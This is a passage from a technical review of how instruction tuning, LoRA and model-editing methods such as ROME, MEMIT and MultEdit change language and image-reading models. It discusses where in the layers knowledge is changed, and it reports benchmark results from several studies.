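With 326 times as much data, the LoRA score rose by only 0.24. On Alpaca, 52 times as much data raised the score from 3.30 to 3.42, and on MedInstruct the score fell from 4.63 to 4.55. Ghosh and colleagues therefore call scaling the data ineffective for LoRA. LoRA with 1,000 examples also beat full tuning with 326,000.

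Full tuning did improve by 1.22 points with more data, and the researchers acknowledge that it might add knowledge at a larger scale. Its low scores may be partly due to the training settings. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.00005 for both methods, five times the starting rate for LIMA's full tuning. On a scale where 1 is the lowest rating, Mistral-7B trained on Alpaca scored 1.20 for factual accuracy with full tuning and 4.29 with LoRA. A score as low as 1.20 looks more like the result of a failed training run than a general effect of full tuning on knowledge.

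They also examined false or unhelpful phrases in the responses. Human experts traced 87% of the sampled phrases from fully tuned models to training examples about a similar concept, but only 13.9% of those from LoRA-tuned models. One fully tuned model's answer to a question about the largest and shortest words in English included material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Full tuning had put new content into these models, even if much of it was wrong or used in the wrong place. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that instruction tuning can change only style.

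Response length is a matter of style, but it also affected accuracy. Models trained on LIMA's long responses kept writing after they ran out of facts and began to invent them. The researchers had GPT-4 shorten the training responses and tuned Llama-2-7B on both versions with LoRA. The model trained on short responses scored 3.16 for factual accuracy, against 2.94 for the other, probably because it had learned to stop sooner and not because it had more knowledge.

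The LoRA matrices in this study were not confined to the late blocks, so the result compares a low-rank change with an unrestricted one, and none of this is evidence about late layers. The position of a word in a sentence is also unrelated to layer depth, because every block contributes to every token of an answer. A model could learn new sentence openings through its early blocks, or new facts through its late ones.

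Ghosh and colleagues also limit their conclusions in ways that the image papers do not repeat. They distinguish instruction tuning from fine-tuning in general, because other training data may teach new abilities or knowledge. They expect that data designed to improve a specific task, such as step-by-step mathematics, may have different effects, and they note that they studied only language.

### Training the output layer alone

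In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the claim about late layers. They froze every block of a base model and trained only a correction to its output layer, so the hidden states for any given text did not change. They call what such a correction can learn "superficial knowledge".

They trained the correction by distillation, which means teaching one model to reproduce the output probabilities of another. Let $h_t$ be the base model's final hidden state before token $t$, $E$ its output layer and $\Delta E$ the correction. The corrected model predicts

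$$P_t^{b} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((E + \Delta E)\,h_t\big)$$

If $P_t^{a}$ is the prediction of the fully aligned model for the same text, training looks for the correction that minimises the KL divergence between the two, added up over all tokens:

$$\min_{\Delta E}\ \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_t^{a}\,\|\,P_t^{b}\big)$$

They chose distillation over ordinary training on reference answers so that the correction would pick up only what alignment had taught the other model. The prompts came from four datasets: GSM (school mathematics problems), Toxigen (a test for toxic statements), AdvBench (harmful requests), and TruthfulQA (a test for common false beliefs). They then tested the models on other questions from the same datasets.

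The table shows results for Llama-2, with the chat version as the aligned model. Higher is better for GSM and TruthfulQA, and lower is better for the other two. The AdvBench column gives the share of responses with the worst possible harm rating.

| Model | GSM | Toxigen | AdvBench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 0.037 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 7B, base with URIAL prompt | 0.049 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
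| 7B, output layer only | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 7B, fully aligned | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 13B, base | 0.066 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 13B, base with URIAL prompt | 0.177 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 13B, output layer only | 0.226 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 13B, fully aligned | 0.324 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The new output layer matched full alignment on toxicity and harmful requests. That makes sense, because a model can avoid a harmful response by opening with a refusal, and base and aligned models differ most in the opening. Chen and colleagues found that the correction brought the KL divergence close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but left more of the difference at later positions.

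In mathematics, the output layer alone recovered 53% of the gain from full alignment in the 7B model and 62% in the 13B model. The share was smaller in two newer models. Mistral-7B rose from 0.224 to 0.277, which is 25% of the gain in the aligned version (0.440). A 3B Qwen model rose from 0.638 to 0.670, which is 38% of the gain in the aligned version (0.723).

On one GSM problem, the correction gave the base model the right method but not the right answer. Toula buys 3 dozen donuts at \$68 per dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at \$80 and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. With the corrected output layer, it first wrote that it would work out the total, then correctly calculated \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. The aligned model followed the same plan and reached the right total, \$694.

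The example also shows the problem with counting tokens. When Chen and colleagues gave the base model the aligned model's solution up to the final sum, it assigned a higher probability to "8" than to the "6" the aligned model wrote. A token-shift analysis counts that digit as one shifted position in a long answer, just like the "To" that replaced a heading mark at the beginning.

Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context, which a linear output layer cannot supply. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show which layers would have to be tuned to add the missing ability. They trained either the output layer alone or, in effect, nothing, and compared both with a model that its developers had tuned much more extensively. Tuning two or three late blocks might close most of the gap or hardly any of it. A late block can compute things that an output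 layer cannot, as the example with two apples showed.

### Why a change of style can raise a reasoning score

The corrected model solved almost four times as many mathematics problems as the 7B base model, although every block that does arithmetic was frozen. One reason is that the researchers took the last number in a response as its answer, and base models often keep writing after they have answered. When asked how many metres a runner covers in a week, the base model gave a wrong total of 180 and then a list of hints, the last of which began with the number 3. The scorer would have recorded 3 even if the total had been the correct 540. A model that stops after its answer, or repeats the answer at the end, gains points without calculating any better.

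The other reason is that the frozen blocks can use what the model has already written, as with listing apples before counting them. Once the model has written "3 dozen donuts", a multiplication sign and the price, the frozen blocks produce 204. In another GSM problem, an alarm rings 4 times, then three times as long, then half as long as that. The base model wrote an incorrect chain of additions that ran up to 89. With the new output layer, it worked through the three sets of rings in order and reached the correct answer, 22.

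On the problem about the runner, however, the corrected model set out its solution clearly but still answered 180, because it did not account for him running his three sprints three times a week.

A further experiment supports the view that the correction mostly brings out existing abilities. Chen and colleagues developed a second kind of correction, which adjusts a model's token scores using that model's highest scores, so it can be moved between models with the same vocabulary. They trained it on the 7B model and attached it to the 13B model, whose GSM accuracy rose from 0.066 to 0.168. Because the correction was learned from a weaker model, it is unlikely to have taught the larger one arithmetic.

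A correct answer is an improvement for the user, whatever its cause. To find the cause, researchers can prompt the untuned model to write out its steps and end with a single number. If it then scores as well as the tuned model, the tuning mainly taught a habit that a prompt could have produced.

### Measuring how much tuning adds

The debate has suffered from the vagueness of words like "superficial". *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) takes it to mean that performance should level off after a few examples, and tests this on models of several families and sizes. Improvements in style and format did level off after about 100 examples. Performance on tasks such as mathematics and questions that need several steps kept rising, roughly as a power law:

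$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is performance, $D$ is the number of training examples and $b$ is a constant. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in data multiplies performance by the same factor. From its error analysis, the paper attributes the gains to better reasoning, and it also reports that tuning can help a model learn information from after its pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes a similar division in a model with one billion weights. A little supervised training taught the model the form of an answer, and its reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. *YUBI-STAG* (2026), a robotics paper, describes the strong form of the hypothesis as contested.

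Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that makes the hypothesis measurable. Let $T$ be a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches the target:

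$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program has to contain everything that adapts the model, such as a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a set of LoRA matrices. Standard software libraries do not count towards its length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once the model is available.

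For several tasks, Chen and colleagues' programs were very short. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must have had most of the ability already.

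The gain is still more than stylistic, because at 72.2% the model correctly answers many problems it used to get wrong. The definition measures how much information an adaptation adds, and a small amount can greatly improve the answers. The definition also partly resolves the disagreement over data, because complexity depends on the target score. A few hundred bytes may be enough for 72%, while 90% could require far more.

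Measured the same way, a pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After the developers applied instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. This alignment training made good performance much easier to reach, but the developers had included the benchmark's training questions in their data, which may explain part of the effect.

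Vergara-Browne and colleagues also repeated the experiment of training only the output layer, using Olmo3-7B, and got neither a short program nor high accuracy. This is understandable, since an output layer is large compared with a typical set of LoRA matrices. They see no reason to limit the word "superficial" to what a linear layer can learn. A change that adds little information may still have to be made in the middle layers, and a change at the very end may add a lot. We therefore can't infer much about which blocks to train from the amount of information that tuning adds.

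Their figures are upper limits on complexity. A working program shows that the complexity is at most the program's length, but a shorter one may exist. A long program is therefore weak evidence that a model lacked an ability.

### Fine-tuning can teach facts, under some conditions

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) began *From Style to Facts* with an experiment that seems to confirm the common view. They fine-tuned Google's commercial model Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in one of ten tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and another model correctly identified the tone of 96.3% of the responses. They then fine-tuned Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about events that happened after its training data ended, and it correctly answered only 11% of questions about them.

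However, the two tasks differ in much more than style and fact. The researchers estimate that a tone contains about 5 bits of information, whereas the articles contain hundreds of facts. The tone model trained on conversations like those in its test, while the fact model trained on articles and then had to answer questions. Many of the facts were also numbers. The researchers varied these factors separately in nearly 4,000 further experiments, all using LoRA.

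Models trained on questions and answers about only 20 facts could recall most of them. Training on questions and answers worked better than training on articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in an article. Numbers were harder to learn than categories, and the models usually got the order of magnitude right but the exact figure wrong. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. It made little difference whether the facts were about the outside world or a character the model was to play. The researchers conclude that teaching facts is not fundamentally harder than teaching a style.

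That contradicts a broad reading of Ghosh and colleagues, in which LoRA cannot add knowledge. The two studies are consistent if the training data determine whether LoRA adds knowledge. General instruction sets mention many facts once or twice, whereas Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters of training text for each fact.

They also found that models able to state a new fact when asked directly often failed to use it as a step in a longer argument, even after training on arguments of that kind. This limit matters for judging comprehension. A hospital's model might likewise learn to name a finding on a scan but fail to use it when recommending what to do next.

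A late-tuned image model that has learned the answer format and little else may have had too few training examples. Style takes very little information to learn, and in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, improvements in style levelled off after about 100 examples. On a small dataset, a model may therefore learn style first, whichever blocks are trained. Showing that the late blocks are the cause requires training other blocks on the same data and finding that the model learns more about the images.

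### What carries over to images

The argument for superficial alignment is that a base text model can already understand most questions because it was pretrained on an enormous amount of text, so tuning only has to bring that ability out. But when a language model is first given an image encoder, the encoder has learned from pictures and the language model has learned from text what apples and bowls are, but the language model's blocks haven't been trained to use image vectors. For those blocks, the first round of visual instruction tuning is closer to pretraining than to alignment, although training the connector alone already gives a model some ability to describe pictures.

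Tuning a finished image model is more like the tuning in the text studies. If the new data are questions about everyday photographs, the model has already seen many similar pictures, and most of the benefit may well come from learning the format. With pathology slides or radar images, the model may have little relevant knowledge and has to learn new visual distinctions. The text results give no reason to think LoRA can't teach a model these distinctions, and LoRA-type training improved a model's grasp of spatial relations in *VisMin*.

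The effect of format on scores certainly carries over to image tasks, as the rise in LLaVA's MME score suggested. The benefit of writing out steps is less certain. A written mathematics problem states every quantity, so the model only has to use them in the right order. To list the apples in a photograph, the model must first see each one. A tuned model might give a well-organised answer, such as "one on the left and one on the right, so two in total", and still miss a third apple behind the bowl.

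For a related reason, when token-shift analysis is applied to answers about images, agreement between the tuned and untuned models does not always mean that the untuned model used the image. Suppose the tuned model writes "There are three apples: one on the left, one on the right and one behind the bowl". When the untuned model predicts the word after "behind the", the text already mentions a third apple, and the question or the earlier text may make "bowl" easy to guess. The untuned model could therefore predict "bowl" without using the photograph. The useful comparison is at "three", which cannot be inferred from the text alone, and it should be made both with and without the photograph.

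## What model editing shows about where to make a change

Instruction tuning changes so many weights at once that its effects are hard to assign to particular layers. In model editing, by contrast, researchers make a small change to the weights, intended to alter a single fact, and then check which answers changed. They choose which layer to edit, so they can compare a change near the input with one near the output. This research produced a well-known argument that late layers affect a model's output but not its stored knowledge.

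### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find the hidden states that a text model relies on when it recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model repeatedly on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store all its hidden states.
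2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back the clean hidden state at one position and one layer. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

They repeat the last step for every position and layer. The importance of each state is its indirect effect:

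$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a similar prompt in GPT-J, a text model with six billion weights. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised the corrupted-run probability to 0.301, that state's indirect effect would be 0.3.

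Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. When they restored the feed-forward and attention contributions separately at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward and 1.6 for attention. A second group of important states appeared in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, where attention mattered more.

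In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a state but kept the outputs of the later feed-forward blocks at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. The early states seem to matter because the middle feed-forward blocks process them. They concluded that these blocks retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in the late layers copies the result to the position where the model produces its answer.

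### Rewriting one matrix

To test this account, they changed the stored fact. The feed-forward part of a block has two matrices. The first produces a long vector of activations, and the second, $W$, turns those activations into the block's contribution to the hidden state. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the activations as a key $k$ that identifies the subject, and $Wk$ as the value stored under that key. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

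1. Run the model on the name "Space Needle" after various short pieces of text, and average the activations at the last token of the name. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the block's normal contribution. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the building remains a building.
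3. Change $W$ so that the key produces the new value:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to limit the edit's effect on other facts. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The added term has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA update, but it comes from a formula rather than from ordinary training.

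A model that completes the prompt with "Paris" may have learned only a new sentence. Researchers therefore ask further questions to test whether its answers are consistent with the new fact wherever it applies. They sometimes call this a changed belief, but here the term means only that consistency.

| Test | Example after the edit | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The Space Needle is in downtown … | Paris |
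| Paraphrase | Where would a visitor find the Space Needle? | Paris |
| Neighbouring fact | In which city is Pike Place Market? | Seattle, as before |
| Implied fact | Which sights are close to the Space Needle? | Sights in Paris |
| Multi-step question | What is the official language of the country where the Space Needle stands? | French |
| Question through an image | Which city is this building in? (with a photograph) | Paris |

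Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that covers the first three tests. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the wanted answer a higher probability than the alternative. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move.

| Method | Direct question | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
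| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The three methods score almost the same on the direct question. Paraphrases alone would not be enough to judge an edit either. A version of MEND, a network trained to produce edits, scored 97.0% on paraphrases but only 5.5% on neighbouring facts, because it changed almost everything else along with the subject.

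A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the reverse statement, that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle, which needs a second edit.

### From early retrieval to the claim about late layers

ROME worked best in the middle layers, with paraphrase performance peaking at layer 18. For comparison, Meng and colleagues edited attention at layer 33 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model completed the original prompt with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still described a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome. On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues summarise the distinction as "Knowing differs from saying" and report that the late edit completely failed to generalise.

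If the middle blocks retrieve a fact and the late blocks only pass it on, a change to the late blocks takes effect after retrieval, so it can alter the model's answer but not the stored fact. For images, the same argument would be that the model has already recognised the apples by the time the late blocks run, so tuning these blocks cannot improve recognition.

The experiment does not establish this much, because the two edits differed in method as well as depth. ROME rewrote a feed-forward matrix with a formula, while the late edit used constrained fine-tuning on attention weights. Constrained fine-tuning also did poorly on paraphrases when applied to a feed-forward layer, as the table shows, so the method could account for part of the late edit's failure. A late change also need not be superficial even though retrieval happens earlier, since late blocks can do computation of their own.

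### Tracing does not say where to edit

Hase and colleagues tested a more basic assumption, that researchers should edit a fact where tracing finds it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and applied ROME at nine layers between the first and the last (28). Many facts seemed to lie outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing them within that range still succeeded.

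They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

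The researchers also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three other editing methods. Across all combinations, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance than the choice of layer alone. That maximum came from an artificial task in which the model had to give the right answer despite the noise used in tracing. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they analyzed only the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects.

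Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. A strong enough addition at one layer could then override what the other layers contributed.

ROME's low score in the last layer is not good evidence for the style-only claim. ROME changes the contribution at the subject's last token, and that change can reach the end of the prompt only through attention in a later block. No block follows the last one, so a change made there cannot reach the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning the last block, however, can change the hidden state at the final position directly.

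These results refute the idea that researchers can use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Even if a model usually retrieves a fact in its middle layers, editing a later layer may still change that fact. But the rewrite score uses the same prompt as the edit, so it doesn't measure whether late edits generalise. A model that had only learned to repeat a sentence would also score well.

In Hase and colleagues' analysis of paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, so depth seems to matter for generalisation. Late edits did better on another measure, whether the model still gives a sensible general description of the subject. An edit can damage this description. For example, after Meng and colleagues edited into GPT-2 XL the claim that Microsoft had developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft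 Office.

### Whether late edits generalise

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. They used ROME to edit GPT-J at different depths and tested the edits on CounterFact and on MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine several facts. For example, to answer which country the tallest building in the world is in, the model has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then its country. An edit can change the first fact, so that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower and the answer is France, or the second, so that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain. The prompts encouraged the model to answer without writing out the steps.

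| Layer edited | Direct question | Paraphrase, CounterFact | Rephrased question, MQuAKE | Two steps, first fact edited | Two steps, second fact edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.5% | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 89.6% | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 97.0% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 73.0% | 31.7% | 3.3% | 10.0% |

The first two result columns only require the model to prefer the new answer to the old one. The MQuAKE columns require it to produce the right answer, which is harder. The rephrased questions in those columns are for edits to the first fact.

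After an edit at layer 20, the model still answered the direct question correctly 94% of the time but got fewer than a third of the rephrased questions right. Of the editing results, this one most strongly supports the view that late changes stay tied to particular wording.

The way ROME works can explain much of the drop. Suppose, for simplicity, that $C$ is the identity matrix. For a prompt with a different key $k$, the edit then changes the block's contribution by

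$$W'k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}k}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

If the two keys have the same length, the fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. He and colleagues compared the keys for original and rephrased prompts and found an average similarity of about 0.80 at layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25. In the simplified formula, a rephrased prompt would therefore receive about 80% of the intended change at layer 5 but only half of it at layer 25. By the later layers, the hidden state at the subject contains more information about the surrounding sentence, so a key taken from one sentence matches the keys from others less closely. Training a late block on many wordings could reduce this problem.

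The two-step results depend on which fact the edit changes. If it changes the first, a late edit may come after the model has identified the building. If it changes the second, an early edit may come before the model has identified the building as the Burj Khalifa. For edits to the second fact, two-step accuracy rose from 3.9% at layer 5 to 10.0% at layer 20, even though the late edit worked much less often on rephrased questions about that fact (28.1%, compared with 79.7%). Both two-step scores are low, but a late edit was sometimes more useful for reasoning than an early one.

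He and colleagues also inserted the same fact at six layers from 5 to 20. Average accuracy on two-step questions rose to 31.6%, compared with 16.1% for layer 5 alone. But the score for neighbouring facts fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the text became much more repetitive.

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit the same pattern but make it harder to argue against late edits in general. It compares ROME at layer 5 with WISE, which keeps an edited copy of a late feed-forward matrix and switches to it when the input resembles an edited fact. The table gives accuracy on multi-step questions.

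| Model and method | First fact edited | Second fact edited |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ROME | 16.66% | 7.81% |
| Llama-3-8B, WISE | 49.85% | 67.36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 10.57% | 8.33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WISE | 8.33% | 33.59% |

ROME did better when the edited fact came first, and WISE, which edits late layers, did better when it came second. On Llama, however, WISE did better in both cases. Its advantage on whole questions is hard to explain, because the two methods differ in much more than depth and because on one MQuAKE test WISE answered only 38.2% of the separate steps correctly, compared with 86.8% for ROME. Still, an edit to the late layers can affect more than the sentence used to make it.

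The training data may matter more than the layer. Yao and colleagues used LoRA in all layers and compared training on plain statements of new facts with training on tasks that use them. If the new fact is that a person is a citizen of Japan, the model might be told that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and have to give the page that mentions the person's country. On a revised version of MQuAKE, accuracy on multi-step questions was 24.6% after training on plain statements and 57.1% after training on the tasks. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) also trains models to reason with edited facts, and reports an improvement of about 10% on paraphrases over EditCoT, an earlier method.

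### When the old answer comes back

Editing methods developed since ROME can handle many more facts. MEMIT spreads each change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once, while AlphaEdit adds a constraint to protect existing knowledge. These methods still often fail when a question requires more than recall. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.4% of the separate steps in the revised MQuAKE correctly, but only 9.6% of the whole questions. *SAKE* (2025) calls this kind of failure a general weakness of current methods, because changing a fact should also change everything that directly depends on it. It adds that reversing an edit does not restore the original model and can badly damage its performance.

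Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that even a simple question can make an edited model return to the old fact. In their example, they edited Llama-3-8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The edited model gives the new name when asked directly, but returns to the old one if the prompt first asks whether Joe Biden is the president.

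In a larger test, the researchers put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the question. AlphaEdit had a perfect score on direct questions, but with the summary added, the model returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases, compared with 55.0% for ROME. A short question containing the old answer brought it back less often, in 34.5% of cases for AlphaEdit and 38.4% for ROME. These rates do not show how often edits fail in ordinary use, because the researchers had selected cases in which this kind of prompt could revive the old answer.

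They then looked inside the model for the cause. The misleading text weakened the new fact in the early layers, at the last token of the subject. In the later layers, some attention heads (separate units within the attention mechanism) added information about the old answer to the last position, until the old answer became more probable than the new one. Part of the output matrix of each of these heads encoded that information.

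This complicates the idea that early layers hold knowledge and late layers put it into words. The late layers were adding factual content that competed with the edit, so changing them could be necessary for the model to use a new fact reliably. There is some support for this from IFMET, a method that extends MEMIT by using additional examples and editing later layers as well. In Yao and colleagues' tests on the revised MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B answered 36.5% of whole multi-step questions correctly after editing with IFMET, compared with 10.0% after MEMIT, while accuracy on the separate steps was almost the same. The extra examples may account for some of this gain.

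### Tracing and editing a model that reads images

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adapted causal tracing to LLaVA and a smaller model based on Phi-2. They paired a photograph of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?" Adding noise to the phrase "this building" and the 576 image vectors disrupted the model so badly that restoring individual layers no longer helped. So they kept the photograph unchanged and replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The model could now answer without the picture, and the probability of "Seattle" fell. They then copied in the contributions of individual layers from the original run and measured how much of that probability returned.

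In LLaVA's language model, feed-forward blocks 1 to 4 had the largest effects. When the text-only model with the same architecture was given text versions of the questions, the important blocks were 4 to 7. Restoring a single layer was enough to find an effect in LLaVA, but finding one in the text-only model required restoring a group of five. Questions that added a condition in the text, such as the year of a film, involved both early and middle blocks.

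The researchers infer that LLaVA retrieves the information it needs earlier than a text model does. But their method changes the question and leaves the picture unchanged. Restoring an early block's contribution at the replaced words may mostly restore the meaning of "this building", and the rest of the model can then locate the building in the picture as usual. The result therefore doesn't show that the first four blocks recognise the building.

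Basu and colleagues also measured the transfer from the image to the question through attention. Most of it came from roughly the last 36 image positions, in the first attention layer. This is hard to reconcile with *Believing Is Seeing*, in which the image's contribution stayed in the image positions until after layer 11. A large transfer doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, so blocking the transfer with attention knockout would be a more direct check.

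Their editing method, MultEdit, rewrites a feed-forward matrix much as ROME does. Its formula is equivalent to

$$W' = W + \frac{(z - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda + k^{\top}k}$$

where $k$ is the key at the last token of a phrase such as "this building", $z$ is a value that produces the right answer, and $\lambda$ is a small number that limits the change. Editing layer 2 worked best. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when the researchers rephrased the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. For questions about rare landmarks, the edited model gave the right answer a probability of 0.83, or 0.79 after rephrasing.

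Edits to the middle and late layers were less effective than early edits but still noticeably raised the probability of the right answer. Basu and colleagues compare this with the finding of Hase and colleagues that editing can work in layers other than those identified by tracing. In the text models too, early edits worked better, but late edits had some effect.

If little information from the photograph has reached the words "this building" by layer 2, the key will be nearly the same for every building. The formula would then apply almost the full change to all of them, and the model might place other buildings in Seattle as well. The researchers' test of unrelated questions, which covered general knowledge and film directors, does not rule this out. Asking the same question with a photograph of a different building would show whether the edit had connected the answer to the picture or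 only to the phrase.

### Tests for edits to visual knowledge

Benchmarks for multimodal editing share several tests. *MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes four. Reliability means giving the new answer, and locality means leaving unrelated answers unchanged, for both text and images. Generalization in this benchmark means giving the new answer for another image of the same thing. Portability means applying the new knowledge to a related question.

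An older benchmark, VLKEB, had become too easy to show much difference between ways of changing a model. Simply fine-tuning LLaVA gave 99.59% reliability, 99.43% on rephrased questions and 95.48% on other images. These scores also mostly measure recognition of a particular person or object, which is a narrower skill than understanding a scene.

MMKE-Bench contains 2,940 pieces of knowledge and 8,363 images, and covers actions and relationships as well as objects. In one example, an edit replaces the image of a football referee's offside signal with an image of the substitution signal and changes where play restarts, so the model has to connect an unfamiliar image with a changed rule. Du and colleagues tested five editing methods on three models. No method was best on every criterion, and visual knowledge was harder to edit than textual knowledge.

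Both parts of such an edit need checking when only the late layers change. A late edit might teach the model the new rule but leave it unable to recognise the signal in another photograph. An edit to the connector could alter how the model reads the signal, but it would also change the vectors for every other image, so the locality test matters more. A fair comparison would require the same examples and tests for both edits.

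*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) changes a fact on the text side of three models that generate both text and images, then uses visual questions to check whether the change carries over to images. It edits only the middle layers, because earlier research had located factual knowledge there. Hase and colleagues' results suggest that this is not a sufficient reason to exclude other layers, and the experiment cannot show whether a late edit would carry over.

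## Training early, middle or late blocks: the direct comparisons

Model editing changes one fact at a time. To see what late tuning does to a whole model, researchers have to train the same model on the same data several times, tuning different blocks each time. Most of the image experiments also train the connector, so these comparisons need a baseline with no tuned blocks to separate out the connector's effect.

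### Frozen language models that read images

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) froze Vicuna-7B, the text model used in LLaVA-1.5, and a separate encoder for images, video or audio. They trained only a small network between the two. The resulting models could caption images, video and audio, although no block of the language model had been trained on them.

At every depth, the image vectors resembled each other much more than they resembled text vectors, so the connector does not achieve this by turning pictures into words. But the model relied on largely the same weights for images and text. Shukor and Cord ranked the weights by their importance for each dataset and compared the top-ranked ones. Of all the weights top-ranked for GQA or VQAv2, two sets of questions about images, 69% were top-ranked for both. For GQA and a set of sound recordings, the figure was 67%.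 When they removed the 30% of weights that mattered least for one image dataset, a captioning model trained on another lost only about one CIDEr point.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA Steering*, also froze the language model but adjusted the image vectors inside every block. For a hidden state $h$ at an image position, the adjustment is

$$\mathrm{MoReS}(h) = W_{\text{up}}\big(\mathrm{Linear}(h) - W_{\text{down}}h\big)$$

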